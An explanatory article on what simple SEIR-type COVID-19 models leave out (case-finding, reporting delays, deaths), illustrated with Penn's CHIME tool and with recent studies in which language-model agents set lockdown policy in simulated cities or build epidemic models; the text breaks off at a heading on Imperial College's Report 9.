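# What simplified epidemic models leave out: case-finding, reporting delays and deaths in COVID-19 projections

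## Simple epidemic models and what a working COVID-19 pipeline adds

An epidemic model is a set of rules, usually equations, for calculating how an infection spreads through a population. The most common kind is the compartmental model, which divides the population into groups, such as susceptible, infectious and recovered, and sets the rates of movement between them. William Kermack and Anderson McKendrick published the classic version in 1927. In 2020, researchers, governments and hospitals used models derived from it to estimate how fast COVID-19 was spreading and what they would need to respond.

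The textbook epidemic model leaves out testing and the delay between an infection and its being reported. It also puts people who die in the same group as people who recover. Anyone who wanted to use such a model in March 2020 had to decide whether those omissions mattered, which depends a good deal on the question the model is meant to answer.

### The SEIR equations

The SEIR model has four groups: susceptible (S), exposed (E), infectious (I) and recovered (R). Exposed people have caught the virus but cannot yet pass it on. In a population of N people, the equations are:

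dS/dt = −βSI/N

dE/dt = βSI/N − σE

dI/dt = σE − γI

dR/dt = γI

Each line gives the rate of change of one group, and people who leave one group enter the next. The transmission rate β is the number of people one infectious person would infect per day if everyone were susceptible. It equals contacts per day multiplied by the chance of transmission per contact. The factor S/N scales this rate down as immunity builds up. Exposed people become infectious at rate σ, so the latent period lasts 1/σ days on average. Infectious people recover at rate γ, so infectiousness lasts 1/γ days on average.

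In the last equation, R is the number of recovered people. Everywhere else it means the reproduction number, the average number of people whom one infected person infects under given conditions. In the SEIR model, the reproduction number is the daily transmission rate times the duration of infectiousness times the susceptible share, or (β/γ)(S/N). At the start, when S/N is close to 1, it is about β/γ. For example, Sturniolo, Waites and colleagues (2021), in *Testing, tracing and isolation in compartmental models*, assumed 13 contacts per person per day, a 3.3 percent chance of transmission per contact, a latent period of five days and an infectious period of seven. These values give a β of about 0.43 and an initial R of about 3.

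R is the average number of people each infected person infects, and it doesn't measure how quickly those infections happen. The growth rate r is the exponential rate at which daily infections rise or fall. Early in the epidemic, r would be β − γ if there were no exposed group. With an exposed group, R = (1 + r/σ)(1 + r/γ). At an R of 3, the numbers above make infections double every 5.6 days, but without the exposed group they would double every 2.4 days. Ignoring the latent period also biases estimates of R made from an observed growth rate. A modeller who saw infections doubling every 5.6 days and assumed a seven-day infectious period with no latent period would put R at about 1.9 instead of 3. Gostic, McGough and colleagues (2020), in *Practical considerations for measuring the effective reproductive number, Rt*, found this bias when they fed simulated SEIR data to an estimation method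 that has no latent period. The method underestimated R whenever the true value was well above 1.

Modellers use the same equations to forecast what will probably happen and to project what would happen under stated assumptions, for instance that schools stay shut until June. *Scenario Design for Infectious Disease Projections* describes forecasts as unconditional predictions and scenario projections as conditional ones. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* explains that forecasters usually keep to short horizons because human behaviour and new variants become so uncertain further out. Scenario modellers look further ahead by assuming values for both. If a lockdown follows a projection that assumed none, the projection may still be right about how many people would have died without it, but this is much harder to check.

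### One infection, from exposure to the record of a death

A real infection leads to a series of events, most of which the equations leave out. *COVID-19 Pandemic Planning Scenarios* (2020), a set of planning figures that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) last updated in March 2021, gives typical intervals between such events that can be used to trace a single infection.

Suppose a 70-year-old woman catches the virus on day 0. Her symptoms begin around day 6, and she takes a test around day 8. If it is positive, she isolates, and the laboratory's report adds her to the count of confirmed cases. She goes into hospital around day 10. About 19 percent of hospital patients her age died. If she is one of them, she dies around day 22, and the authorities receive the report of her death around day 45. These dates are rough because they add up averages and medians from different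 groups of patients. The delays also vary widely. For a quarter of deaths in her age group, the report arrived 59 days or more after the death.

Most infected people are never recorded as confirmed cases. CDC's best estimate was that 30 percent of infected people never have symptoms. Antibody surveys at ten American sites in the spring of 2020 suggested about 11 infections for every reported case, with a range of 6 to 24 across the sites. The share of infections recorded as confirmed cases is called ascertainment, so 11 infections per reported case means an ascertainment of about 9 percent.

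An SEIR model includes only a person's exposure, the start of their infectiousness and its end. Nobody observes any of these events. Even the onset of symptoms does not mark the move from exposed (E) to infectious (I), since CDC estimated that half of all transmission from people who develop symptoms happens before the symptoms appear.

### Case-finding changes the epidemic

Of the events on that calendar, isolation is the one that most directly alters how many people she infects. Case-finding means testing, contact tracing and isolation that identify infected people and shorten the time in which they infect others, and a compartmental model can represent the simplest form of it with one extra term. Suppose that health workers find and isolate infectious people at a rate δ per day. An infectious person now stops spreading the virus in one of two ways, by recovering (rate γ) or by going into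 isolation (rate δ). The average time spent infectious and at large falls from 1/γ to 1/(γ + δ) days, and so

R = β/(γ + δ)

where it was β/γ before. Setting R to 1 gives the detection rate that just stops growth, δ = β − γ.

With the numbers from Sturniolo and colleagues, this critical rate is 0.29 per day, which means testing every infectious person about every three and a half days. Since nobody knows in advance who is infectious, and some infectious people never have symptoms, everyone would have to be tested that often, which Sturniolo and colleagues call "a herculean effort". Testing every five days only reduces R from 3 to 1.25, which is not enough for control, but in a simulated population of 67 million it cut the peak number of infections from about 20 million to about 2 million. If people also halve their contacts, testing every fortnight is enough for control.

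Case-finding in early 2020 was much weaker. Crokidakis (2020), in *Modeling the early evolution of the COVID-19 in Brazil*, applied this kind of model to Brazilian data up to 25 March 2020 and assumed that testing reached 15 percent of infectious people, after five days on average, which gives a δ of 0.03 per day. In the example above, that rate lowers R from 3 to about 2.5. This may be a fair estimate of the effect of limited testing, though Crokidakis did not measure the 15 percent.

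The formula assumes that isolated people infect nobody and that an infectious person is equally likely to be detected on any day of the infectious period. It can therefore overstate the effect of testing when people wait for symptoms before taking a test, because on CDC's figures they have already done half of their spreading by then. It can also understate the effect of testing. *Possible effects of mixed prevention strategy for COVID-19 epidemic* describes a programme that tests everyone, so some people are quarantined during the latent stage, before they can infect others. This multiplies R by a further factor of σ/(σ + δ), in the notation used above. With a latent period of five days and a perfect test every five days, the factor is one half, and R drops from 1.25 to about 0.6. Real tests often miss infections that early. They also produce false positives, and the same model includes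 the quarantine of susceptible people who receive them.

Contact tracing is harder to include in a compartmental model, because whether a tracer reaches someone depends on whom that person met, and the model doesn't track individual contacts. Earlier modellers isolated a fixed fraction of exposed people or cut transmission by a fixed amount. Sturniolo and colleagues object that neither shortcut shows how the speed of testing and tracing affects success. They instead derived a tracing rate from the probability that a person in each group has recently had contact with an infectious one. In their model, if infectious people are tested only once a fortnight on average, testing alone achieves little, but also tracing 30 to 40 percent of contacts, with a two-day delay, roughly halves the peak. Their equations tracked the results of an agent-based model, which simulates each person separately, over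 a wide range of realistic values and with a small fraction of the computation.

Some working models for governments did include all this. *A COVID-19 vaccination model for Aotearoa New Zealand* assumes four days from symptoms to a positive result and, once the authorities have spotted an outbreak, a 70 percent chance that tracers will find each infection, after six days on average. These are strong assumptions, and any error in them carries over into the projection. δ can also vary. *A Behaviour and Disease Model of Testing and Isolation* (2025) splits the population into people who have taken up protective behaviour and people who have not, and subtracts from R a separate term for the infections that isolation prevents in each group. The value of testing therefore changes as people change their habits during an epidemic.

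### Ascertainment and delay change the data

Ascertainment and reporting delay (the time between an event and its appearance in published data) change what officials see. They affect the epidemic itself only if somebody reacts to the figures. For example, the people the woman has already infected are the same whether her case appears in Tuesday's figures or the following Monday's.

To get from simulated infections to the numbers in a daily bulletin, a modeller needs an observation model, the part of a model that turns infections into the cases, admissions and deaths that would be reported. For cases it looks like this:

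C(t) = Σ a(t − s) · i(t − s) · f(s), summed over all delays s

Here C(t) is the number of cases reported on day t, i(t − s) is the number of people infected s days earlier, a(t − s) is the share of those infections that will ever be recorded, and f(s) is the proportion of recorded infections that are reported after s days. This calculation, called a convolution, multiplies each day's infections by the share that will be recorded, spreads the result over the following days and weeks according to the delay distribution f, and adds up the cases reported on the same day.

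The formula shows why missing most infections need not distort the estimated growth rate. If infections grow as e^(rt) and ascertainment is a constant a, then C(t) is a constant multiple of e^(rt). The multiplier absorbs both the missing cases and the delay, so the growth rate is still r. A country that consistently records 9 percent of its infections underestimates their number by a factor of 11 but still gets the correct doubling time. For the same reason, as Gostic and colleagues point out, estimates of R stay unbiased when the observed share is constant, although the usual confidence intervals are too narrow because they don't account for the missing cases.

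If ascertainment also grows, at a rate g, reported cases grow at r + g, and the case series alone isn't enough to separate the two rates. If testing expands so that the recorded share of infections doubles in a month, reported cases double even when the epidemic is flat. Changes on this scale did occur. *Integrative modelling of reported case numbers and seroprevalence reveals time-dependent test efficiency* combined case reports with antibody surveys and estimated that 10 to 40 percent of infections were reported at the beginning of March and 25 to 50 percent in April and May. The ranges overlap, so the size of the rise is uncertain, but most of it came from better detection of people without symptoms, as expected from wider testing. In *Wrong but Useful*, Holmdahl and Buckee (2020) warned that models fitted to confirmed cases "are unlikely to be reliable", because the confirmed fraction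 varied between places as well as over time.

Reporting delays distort the case curve most when the trend changes direction. Because f spreads each day's infections over many reporting days, a sharp peak in infections becomes a lower, later and broader peak in cases. The simplest correction is to shift the case curve back by the average delay. Gostic and colleagues tested this on simulated epidemics and found it tolerable when delays are short, fairly uniform and well known. It failed to recover the true curve from deaths, where delays are long and variable. Subtracting a randomly drawn delay from each case's report date did worse, because it spreads the curve out a second time. Deconvolution, which mathematically reverses the spreading, did best, but it gives inaccurate results if the modeller has the delay distribution wrong.

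Case counts for the most recent days are incomplete because some people who caught the virus last week have not been tested yet, and other people's results have not reached the database. This shortfall, called right truncation, makes nearly every epidemic curve dip at the end. According to *A renewal-equation approach to estimating Rt and infectious disease case counts*, naive estimates of growth or R from such data probably understate how serious an outbreak is.

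The usual remedy for reporting delays is nowcasting, which means estimating how many events have already happened from incomplete reports and the known pattern of delay. If 40 percent of tests taken on a given day have in the past reached the database within three days, and 200 positives from three days ago have arrived, the nowcast is 500. This correction is itself a model, and it assumes that the pattern of delay hasn't changed. If the laboratories have sped up and the true proportion is 60 percent, the right answer is about 333, and the nowcast shows a surge that didn't happen. Analysts have built a good deal of nowcasting software since 2020. Milando, Vega Yon and colleagues (2026), in *A vision for estimation of the instantaneous reproductive number*, describe two broad approaches. One works backwards from reports to infections. The other simulates infections forwards through an observation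 model and adjusts them until the simulated reports match the real ones. They also cite a comparison of eight estimation methods on German COVID-19 data, in which the results differed substantially, largely because the teams had made different assumptions about smoothing and the time between successive infections.

All of this affects only the data until someone acts on it. A government that closes restaurants when reported cases pass a threshold will do so a week or two after infections passed it, and the epidemic grows in the meantime. The delay then affects the epidemic itself by postponing the drop in the transmission rate, β.

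### Deaths count in three ways

Deaths are first of all an outcome, often the one that governments care about most. To project them, a modeller can run an ordinary SEIR model, multiply infections by the infection fatality rate (IFR), and spread the result over the following weeks. The IFR is the share of all infected people, detected or not, who die of the infection. The model needs no new compartment, because neither the dead nor the recovered affect transmission. For the same reason, many modellers read the R in SEIR as "removed" and do not separate deaths from recoveries.

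In 2020, newspapers could calculate the case fatality rate (CFR), the share of confirmed cases who die, but not the IFR. Missed infections make the CFR higher than the IFR. With 11 infections per confirmed case, an IFR of 0.5 percent would appear as a CFR of 5.5 percent if every death was recorded. The delay between testing and death lowers the CFR while the epidemic is growing. On the calendar above, death comes two weeks after the test, and if cases double every six days, they multiply fivefold in that time. Dividing today's deaths by today's cases would then give about a fifth of the risk that those patients face. Age matters more than either missed infections or delay. CDC put the IFR at 0.05 percent for people aged 18 to 49 and at 9 percent for those over 65, so a single national figure holds only for a given mix of ages among the infected.

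Modellers can also use deaths as data, since death counts depend less than confirmed cases on who can get a test. Holmdahl and Buckee rate hospital and death counts as more reliable than confirmed cases, provided the modeller knows how they relate to infections. That is difficult, because estimating infections from deaths requires the IFR and the full distribution of delays, and errors in either directly affect the estimate. Deaths also occur well after infection, so they provide little information about infections in the most recent weeks.

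Leaving out deaths can distort the projection of the epidemic itself. If fear keeps people at home as deaths rise, β falls, and an SEIR model with a fixed β will project a higher and earlier peak than the one that occurs. A modeller can easily write β as a decreasing function of recent deaths, but how steeply it should decrease depends on human behaviour, and in the spring of 2020 nobody had the data to estimate that.

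### Why modellers leave these features out

The extra terms for case-finding, reporting delays and deaths are not difficult, and most people who build simple epidemic models know them well. The hospital model CHIME is a better example than most of why modelers still leave such terms out.

On 14 March 2020 Penn Medicine (2020), the University of Pennsylvania's health system, announced the COVID-19 Hospital Impact Model for Epidemics. Its managers wanted to know only how many beds, intensive-care places and ventilators COVID-19 patients would need over the coming days and weeks. The data scientists used an SIR model, which lacks even the exposed group. Weissman, Crane-Droesch and colleagues write in *Locally Informed Simulation to Predict Hospital Capacity Needs During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, published that April, that they chose it "for simplicity and speed of deployment". The tool was working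 two days after the managers asked for projections. A more elaborate model would have taken longer, needed inputs that nobody could yet supply with confidence, and been harder for clinicians to follow.

Missing data was a constraint. When the team ran its main analysis, from 23 March, the region had 157 known infections, a number that reflected the shortage of tests as much as the spread of the virus. According to the documentation from Code for Philly, the civic-technology group that hosted the software, CHIME instead estimates infections from the number of COVID-19 patients in hospital, the hospital's share of the regional market and the percentage of infected people who need admission. Penn had 13 patients, a 15 percent share and an assumed admission rate of 2.5 percent, which gives nearly 3,500 infections, 22 times the official count. CHIME therefore included a crude correction for undetected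 infections, even though it did not model testing. At Ochsner Health in Louisiana, Fort, Seoane and colleagues (2020), in *Locally Informed Modeling to Predict Hospital and Intensive Care Unit Capacity*, adapted the tool for eight hospitals and used intensive-care admissions in the same way while test results were delayed.

CHIME's documentation lists no input for the delay between infection and hospital admission. This omission causes two errors, which cancel while the epidemic grows at a steady rate. Patients in hospital today caught the virus about ten days ago, so CHIME's estimate of current infections is an estimate of infections ten days earlier. The tool then converts infections into admissions with no delay. The errors stop cancelling when the growth rate changes. If a user enters a halving of social contact, the doubling time rises from 6 days to 27.5, and growth in projected admissions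 slows immediately. Real admissions would keep growing at the old rate for about ten days, long enough to triple.

Penn's base case projected that demand would peak at 4,467 patients after 56 days, against 1,045 existing beds. The 95 percent range ran from 1,738 to 8,966, and changing the doubling time from ten days to two raised the central estimate of the peak from 3,131 to 12,650. Compared with that uncertainty, adding an exposed group or a separate count of deaths would have been a minor refinement. The managers needed to know only whether they would run out of beds and roughly when, and the model projected that they would in 31 to 53 days. Based on that projection, they cancelled elective surgery, declined some transfers from other hospitals and obtained a state waiver to keep building a new tower, which was to add 119 beds in time for the projected surge. Weissman and colleagues had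 not yet tested the projections against what happened, so these early decisions are evidence that the model was useful, but not that it was accurate.

Even an SIR model can need more data than are available. *Prediction of hospital bed capacity during the COVID-19 pandemic* rejected such models because it had no local figures for doubling times or the effect of social distancing. More detailed models need still more data, and they also raise the problem of identifiability, which is whether the available data can determine a parameter's value or several values fit equally well. Crokidakis estimated an R of 5.25 for Brazil by assuming eight initial infections; an assumption of four would have fitted the same case curve equally well and given 3.1. In *Compartmental Models for COVID-19 and Control via Policy Interventions*, Mehta and Kasmanoff (2022) fitted several models to Italy's first wave,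 and their estimates of the reported share of infections ranged from 11 to 76 percent. A modeller who adds a parameter that the data cannot determine has to assume its value, and readers may then mistake the assumption for a finding.

Simple models also have advantages. When a model has three or four parameters, a hospital manager can change one, watch the curve move and understand why. Holmdahl and Buckee argue that many epidemic models are meant for this kind of use, working out what various assumptions imply about a process too nonlinear for intuition. Sturniolo and colleagues, who had put considerable work into adding contact tracing to a compartmental model, likewise think that for many purposes coarse models that need little computation are more useful than detailed ones whose data requirements nobody can meet.

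CHIME's simplifications are safe only for the question it was meant to answer. The model does not separate patients who recover from patients who die. Weissman and colleagues judged that this probably made little difference to short-term bed numbers, but warned against using the tool to estimate later care needs or the health of the population. The documentation set the default horizon at 30 days because the model should predict only a few weeks ahead. In Penn's own base case, the peak was almost twice that far away. The software had meanwhile drawn visitors from more than 150 countries, and any of them could extend the horizon by entering a larger number.

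## A simulated city run by an AI agent: a model without testing, delays or deaths

CHIME modelled a real region, so events there could prove its projections wrong. In a January 2026 study, an AI agent governs a city simulated entirely by an SEIR model with similar omissions. Because the model's equations determine everything that happens in the city, leaving out testing, delays and deaths can't make a projection wrong. The omissions do change how hard the agent's job is, and therefore how much evidence its success provides about governing a real city.

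### The mayor and the city

In *AI Agents as Policymakers in Simulated Epidemics*, Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan (2026) used GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI language model, to set restrictions in a simulated city. The prompt casts the model as Jennifer, the pragmatic mayor of a city of one million people, and instructs it to keep the city open unless case numbers clearly justify restrictions. Every simulated week, the agent receives the latest case count, its previous decision and five past weeks drawn at random from its memory, with recent weeks more likely to be drawn. It returns a shutdown level between 0 and 100 percent, forecasts of the coming week's cases with and without that shutdown, and a one- or two-sentence explanation. The program then simulates the next seven days of the epidemic and prompts the agent again. Each simulation starts with one infectious person and lasts a year, and the agent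 begins making decisions in week 6.

The epidemic follows the SEIR equations, with a latent period of 4 days and an infectious period of 10. The transmission rate is the product of four factors:

β = 0.2 × b × g × ε

Here 0.2 per day is the rate when nobody does anything about the virus. The factor g equals 1 − 0.8G, where G is the mayor's shutdown level written as a fraction, so even a complete shutdown leaves a fifth of transmission in place. The factor ε is random noise, which the program draws each day from between 0.5 and 1.5. The factor b represents the public's own caution and is the only difference between the study's two worlds.

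In the first world b is always 1, so people ignore the disease unless the mayor restricts them. In the second world b = 1/(1 + 0.0005C), where C is the previous week's average number of reported cases per day. This version is called SEIRb, with b for behaviour, and Ghaffarzadegan had earlier worked on it as a forecasting model. R starts at 2 in both worlds. In the first, the mayor needs a shutdown of 62.5 percent to stop the early growth. In the second, growth also stops without a shutdown at about 2,000 reported cases a day, because people have by then halved transmission on their own.

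Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan tried four versions of the mayor in each world and ran each version ten times, for a total of 80 simulated years. The basic version is a single agent with the prompt described above. Another version is a single agent with an extra plain-language paragraph about feedback in epidemics: infections lead to more infections, growing immunity slows the spread and restrictions reduce it. For the second world, the paragraph also includes that people become careful when cases rise and relax when cases fall. The other two versions are ensembles, one with the extra paragraph and one without, in which the program calls the same model ten times and averages the answers.

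The table compares cumulative cases over the year with those under the basic agent.

| Version of the mayor | First world: only restrictions change behaviour | Second world: people also react to cases |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with the paragraph | About a third fewer | About a third fewer |
| Ten agents without the paragraph | About a third more | Slightly more |
| Ten agents with the paragraph | About half as many | About a third fewer |

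Every version tightened restrictions as cases rose and relaxed them as cases fell. The agents with the paragraph did so earlier, and in the first world they also cut transmission more over the year. In the second world the average cut was about the same for all four versions, so most of the gain there probably came from timing. The agents with the paragraph also made better forecasts.

It is less clear why ten agents without the paragraph did worse than one. Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan suggest that a single poor decision, such as lifting all restrictions, can have a disproportionate influence on the average. That is unlikely to be the main reason, since each agent has only a tenth of the weight. If nine agents choose a 50 percent shutdown and one chooses zero, the average is still 45 percent. Their other suggestion, that averaging amplifies inertia, fits their statistical analysis better, because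 the best predictor of the mayor's decision in any week was the previous week's decision. Given the same recent cases and memories, the ensemble without the paragraph set restrictions about 2 percentage points lower than the basic agent in the first world, and the ensemble with it set them about 3 points higher. Because each decision influences the next, these small differences can add up over a year.

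The study measures how much the mayor reduced transmission, but not the economic harm from the restrictions. Judged by cases alone, the best mayor would close everything in week 6 and never reopen, so R would fall to 0.4 and the epidemic would die out. "Better" in the table therefore means fewer infections, and it doesn't show whether the mayor balanced health and the economy well, as the prompt asks.

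### What the mayor doesn't have to deal with

The model calculates reported cases per day as E/L, the number of exposed people divided by the latent period, which is the rate at which people become infectious. It therefore counts every infection, with or without symptoms, as a reported case as soon as the person becomes infectious, although nobody in 2020 had case data that complete and immediate.

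Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan acknowledge that "the agent receives perfect information about weekly case counts", whereas real policymakers face "substantial reporting delays and measurement error". They propose adding such delays and errors in future work.

The paper's list of limitations does not mention case-finding or deaths. In the simulated city, the mayor knows about every infectious person from the first day of infectiousness, but can use this information only to adjust the shutdown level. Reporting a case has no consequence for the infected person, who goes on infecting others for an average of ten days. A city that could identify cases this well could isolate them and end the epidemic within weeks, without closing its restaurants.

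Nobody in the city dies either, because everyone who leaves the infectious group recovers. The prompt contains no figures for deaths or hospital beds, and the only indication of how serious the disease might be is a comparison with influenza.

That comparison mistakenly mixes weekly and daily figures. To give the agent a sense of scale, the prompt includes the city's 700 flu cases a week during flu season. The epidemic figure beside it also looks like a weekly total, but the program calculates it as a daily average, so when the prompt shows 700 cases, the true total for the week is 4,900. At its initial growth rate, the epidemic takes 32 days to grow sevenfold, so a mayor who waited for the displayed figure to match a normal flu season would wait about a month too long. All eight combinations of world and agent share this error, and it probably doesn't invalidate the comparisons between them,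 but it may partly explain why the basic agent was slow to act.

### Putting the three omissions back

The calculations below use the study's parameters but are illustrations, not results from the study. They describe the early epidemic, before immunity, caution or restrictions have slowed it.

With a β of 0.2 per day and an infectious period of 10 days, R is 0.2 × 10 = 2. The growth rate r solves (1 + 4r)(1 + 10r) = 2, which gives about 0.061 per day and a doubling time of about 11.4 days.

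Suppose that the city detects one infection in four, and that each detected case takes seven days to reach the mayor. The epidemic grows by a factor of e^(0.061 × 7), or 1.53, in that time, so the mayor sees 0.25/1.53, or about 16 percent, of current infections. A mayor who acts when the count reaches a fixed level will act 30 days later than with perfect data. The reporting delay accounts for 7 of those days. The missed infections account for the other 23, because infections must quadruple before the detected count reaches that level.

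Missed infections delay the mayor's response more than slow reporting does here, but they are easier to correct for. A mayor who knows that the city detects a quarter of infections can multiply reported cases by four. Multiplying by 1.53 to make up for the reporting delay works only while the growth rate stays the same, and a shutdown is meant to change it. After an effective shutdown, reported cases would keep rising for at least another week. A mayor who reacts to the latest figures might tighten restrictions again even though the first round was enough, and later keep them longer than necessary.

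In the first world, the forecast by the agent in the study rose by 0.97 cases for each additional case in last week's count, so the agent was roughly predicting that next week would look like last week. While the epidemic grows unchecked, a forecast that repeats an up-to-date count is 35 percent too low a week later. If the count is a week old, the forecast is 57 percent too low, even before allowing for missed infections.

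Underreporting would also make the agent's decisions worse. In the first world, the agent responded to roughly how far last week's daily cases exceeded the average in the weeks it remembered, adding about 7 percentage points of shutdown for every extra 1,000 daily cases. If the city reported only a quarter of its cases and the agent followed the same rule, it would add less than 2 points for every extra 1,000 actual daily cases.

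In the second world, the public sees the same reported case counts as the mayor, so missing infections would change the epidemic as well as the data. If people responded to reported cases exactly as before, but the city missed three infections in four, they would halve transmission at 8,000 new infections a day instead of 2,000.

Case-finding would let the mayor close fewer businesses. If health workers find and isolate infectious people at a rate of 0.1 per day, R becomes 0.2/(0.1 + 0.1) = 1, and the epidemic stops growing with every business open. They would have to find half of all infectious people before they recover, after an average of five days of infectiousness, which is hard when many people have no symptoms. The weaker detection assumed above, which finds one infectious person in four before recovery, corresponds to a rate of 0.033 per day. If the city isolates those people as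 soon as it finds them, R falls to 1.5, and the shutdown needed to stop growth falls from 62.5 percent to about 42 percent.

Suppose the infection fatality rate is 0.7 percent and death comes 21 days after infection. Each death today then corresponds to about 143 infections three weeks ago. The epidemic has since grown by a factor of 3.6, so there are about 510 new infections today for each death. On a day with one death, the mayor in the study would see about 410 cases rather than 510, because newly infected people take a few days to become infectious. With the delay and the missed infections, but without isolation, the mayor would see about 67.

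Deaths would therefore give the mayor a late warning but a much stronger reason to act. An uncontrolled epidemic with an R of 2 eventually infects about 80 percent of the population, which at this IFR means about 5,600 deaths in a city of one million. An agent that knew this might not have waited for the case count to look worse than flu. An agent facing a disease with an IFR of 0.01 percent would have good reason to do less than the agents in the study did, but it would score lower in the study for doing so.

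### What the agent's success is worth

Perfect data make the agent's task easier than a real mayor's, but the absence of isolation makes it harder, because the agent must rely on shutdowns to prevent infections that testing could help prevent. The model also leaves out deaths, which a real mayor would weigh heavily. The design alone doesn't show whether the same agent would do better or worse in a more realistic city. The reductions of a third and a half are results for this simulated city, not estimates of what an AI adviser could have achieved in 2020.

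The comparison between agents with and without the extra paragraph is more reliable, since they governed the same city with the same quality of information. It shows that a short causal explanation can make a small language model act earlier in an epidemic. Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan tested only one model systematically, after finding the older GPT-4's responses inconsistent, so the effect may be smaller in a more capable model whose training already covers the explanation.

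The paragraph might help more if the data were poor, because an agent that expects exponential growth has a reason to act before the figures look alarming, and this is most valuable when the figures are late. But the paragraph also accurately describes the simulated city. In the first world, it even includes the fact that residents ignore the disease unless the government imposes restrictions. It doesn't mention missed infections or late reports, so an agent that took it as a complete account might trust the case count too much. Running the same experiment with a delay in the case count would settle whether the paragraph still helps, and would need only a small change to the program.

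There is some evidence that bad data make epidemics harder to control. In *Toward World Models for Epidemiology*, Memon, Su and colleagues (2026) simulated a health authority that relied on people's own reports of mask-wearing and vaccination. All their scenarios began with the same level of transmission, but R took longer to fall below 1 when more people misreported, because the authority overestimated compliance and did too little. They also argue that a model for policymaking should treat true infections as hidden and let policy change the data as well as the disease, neither of which the mayor's simulated city does.

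*EpiWorld* (Memon, Su and colleagues, 2026), a later system from largely the same group, comes closer to the conditions that real governments faced. It gives language models weekly cases, hospitalisations and deaths from US states between December 2020 and February 2022. It also includes a neural network trained to predict how these series respond to policy, including the lags between them. The agent can try out a policy in the network, and the system stores lessons from these trials for later decisions. For the Omicron wave, the same network projected that the agent's policies would have cut cumulative hospitalisations over eight weeks by 59 percent compared with what the states actually did.

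Nobody has independently tested that 59 percent figure, because the real Omicron wave cannot be rerun. For a separate set of simulated COVID-19 epidemics, Memon and colleagues reran the policies in the SEIR simulator that had produced the training data. The reduction was 25.5 percent in the simulator and 22 percent in the network, so at least in that setting the agent was not just exploiting the network's mistakes. They also found that an agent applying lessons from Omicron to a simulated first wave responded too weakly, which made outcomes 12 percent worse. EpiWorld handles delays, but it both learns from and predicts reported series, without separately estimating how many infections the reports miss.

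*Coordinated Pandemic Control with Large Language Model Agents as Policymaking Assistants* (2026) describes regional authorities as "relying on delayed or incomplete information". As a remedy, it assigns an agent to each region, and the agents share information and jointly adjust travel between regions. This helps when one region has information that another lacks, but it can't recover infections that no region has detected.

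### When AI builds the model

Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan chose the epidemic model themselves and left only the decisions to AI. In other recent systems, AI agents build the model, so they also decide what to leave out. None of the three systems below adds a full observation model, with both ascertainment and delay, by default.

In *EpidemIQs*, Samaei, Sahneh and colleagues (2025) built a team of AI agents that takes a research question, searches the literature, designs a contact network and a compartmental model, runs simulations and writes a paper, at an average cost of $1.57. The system has no model of testing, reporting delays or deaths, and doesn't need one for most of its work, because its main test questions are theoretical, such as what share of a network's members must be vaccinated to stop an epidemic. Samaei and colleagues distinguish such tests from "the empirical calibration required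 for real-world epidemiological forecasting".

The Epydemix Agent Framework is meant for more applied work. In *Driving Epidemic Models with AI Agents*, Gozzi, Cattuto and Vespignani (2026) added a layer to the existing Epydemix software library that lets an agent describe a scenario in a short configuration file and leave the calculations to tested code. The agent can choose a standard model such as SIR or SEIR and add vaccination, waning immunity, hospital care or deaths. In one test task, 5 percent of infected people go to hospital and 15 percent of those die, which gives an infection fatality rate of 0.75 percent.

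Reporting gets much less attention. In two of the five test tasks, the agent simulates an outbreak, saves the number of people infected at each date in a column headed "cases", and then fits a model of the same kind to that column. This is a reasonable way to test whether an agent can operate the fitting software, because the right answer is known. But these "cases" are a complete and immediate count of everyone infected, which no health department has. The simplest way to add ascertainment and delay is to apply them to a simulation's results after it has run, but the configuration file doesn't support such calculations. An agent can write its own code for this, but it then loses the framework's automatic checks.

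*Agentic Framework for Epidemiological Modeling* (Datta, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes EPIAGENT, a system designed to turn a written scenario into a flow graph (a diagram of compartments and the permitted movements between them) and then into a program that it fits to data. Deaths are a standard output, and in the main case study the fitting procedure compares simulated infections and deaths directly with the observed series. The specification for a second case study, based on published models of behaviour during COVID-19, includes a detection rate that the fitting can adjust, a fixed reporting delay and fixed infection fatality rates by age. EPIAGENT can therefore include the main parts of an observation model when people ask for them.

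The same is largely true of case-finding. When EPIAGENT could consult passages from epidemiology textbooks, its graphs included compartments for quarantine and isolation where the scenario required them. Without those passages, the language model typically left out quarantine and isolation and used an SEIR model with an added compartment for deaths, which is close to the simple model many people would write down first.

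None of the checks these three groups describe tests specifically for a missing observation model. The Epydemix framework checks every parameter against a permitted range before a run and stores the settings with the results so that others can repeat the calculation. These checks catch impossible values but not questionable assumptions. When Gozzi and colleagues asked for a "rapid" vaccination campaign in Italy without giving a rate, four agents using the framework produced valid configurations, but the rates they chose led to peaks ranging from 1,090 to 45,161 hospital patients. The main comparison, across 50 agent sessions, measured time, cost and the amount of text produced, but not whether the answers were correct. Gozzi and colleagues call for a shared benchmark that would measure correctness.

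EPIAGENT's checks concern the structure of the model. Susceptible people must pass through the exposed group before they become infectious, no one may leave the dead group, and no compartment may become negative. EPIAGENT also checks that scenarios differ in the expected direction, for instance that more vaccination leads to fewer infections. In tests without the graph check, wrong graphs led to wrong projections in more than 87 percent of cases. Datta and colleagues also show a wrong graph that produced plausible curves because the fitting compensated by adjusting other parameters.

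But a rule about structure is only a rough guide to whether an omission matters. One program counted as invalid because it calculated deaths as a fraction of recoveries. This makes almost no difference in practice, since with a fraction of 0.7 percent, 0.695 percent of infected people die. In another example, the scenarios required projections of hospitalisations, but the graph had no hospital compartment. The checking agent noted the omission, suggested that a later step might handle it, and passed the graph as valid. A later step could calculate hospitalisations, just as a modeller can calculate deaths outside an SEIR model, but the code template for that case study returns only infections and deaths.

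EpidemIQs relies more on agents reviewing each other's work. One agent criticises drafts, another inspects the plots, and a human can approve each phase. Human experts judged 79 percent of the trials successful. They gave a sample of the finished papers an average of about 8 out of 10, while a language model acting as reviewer gave about 9. In one of the failures, an agent wrote its own program to simulate an epidemic in which people's contacts changed over time. The program updated people in the wrong order, so the first infected people recovered before they could infect anyone else, and the simulated outbreak was too small. A second agent detected that the result disagreed with the theory, but attributed the mismatch to the changing contacts and left the error uncorrected.

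## Imperial College's Report 9, March 2020: projections without contact tracing

The best-known COVID-19 projection came from a model far more detailed than SEIR. In *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions*, Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020) simulated the epidemic in Britain and the United States under various restrictions. Imperial College London published the paper on 16 March as the ninth in a series, and most people call it Report 9. The simulation placed individual people in homes, schools and workplaces, but none of its scenarios included contact tracing.

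### How the simulation worked

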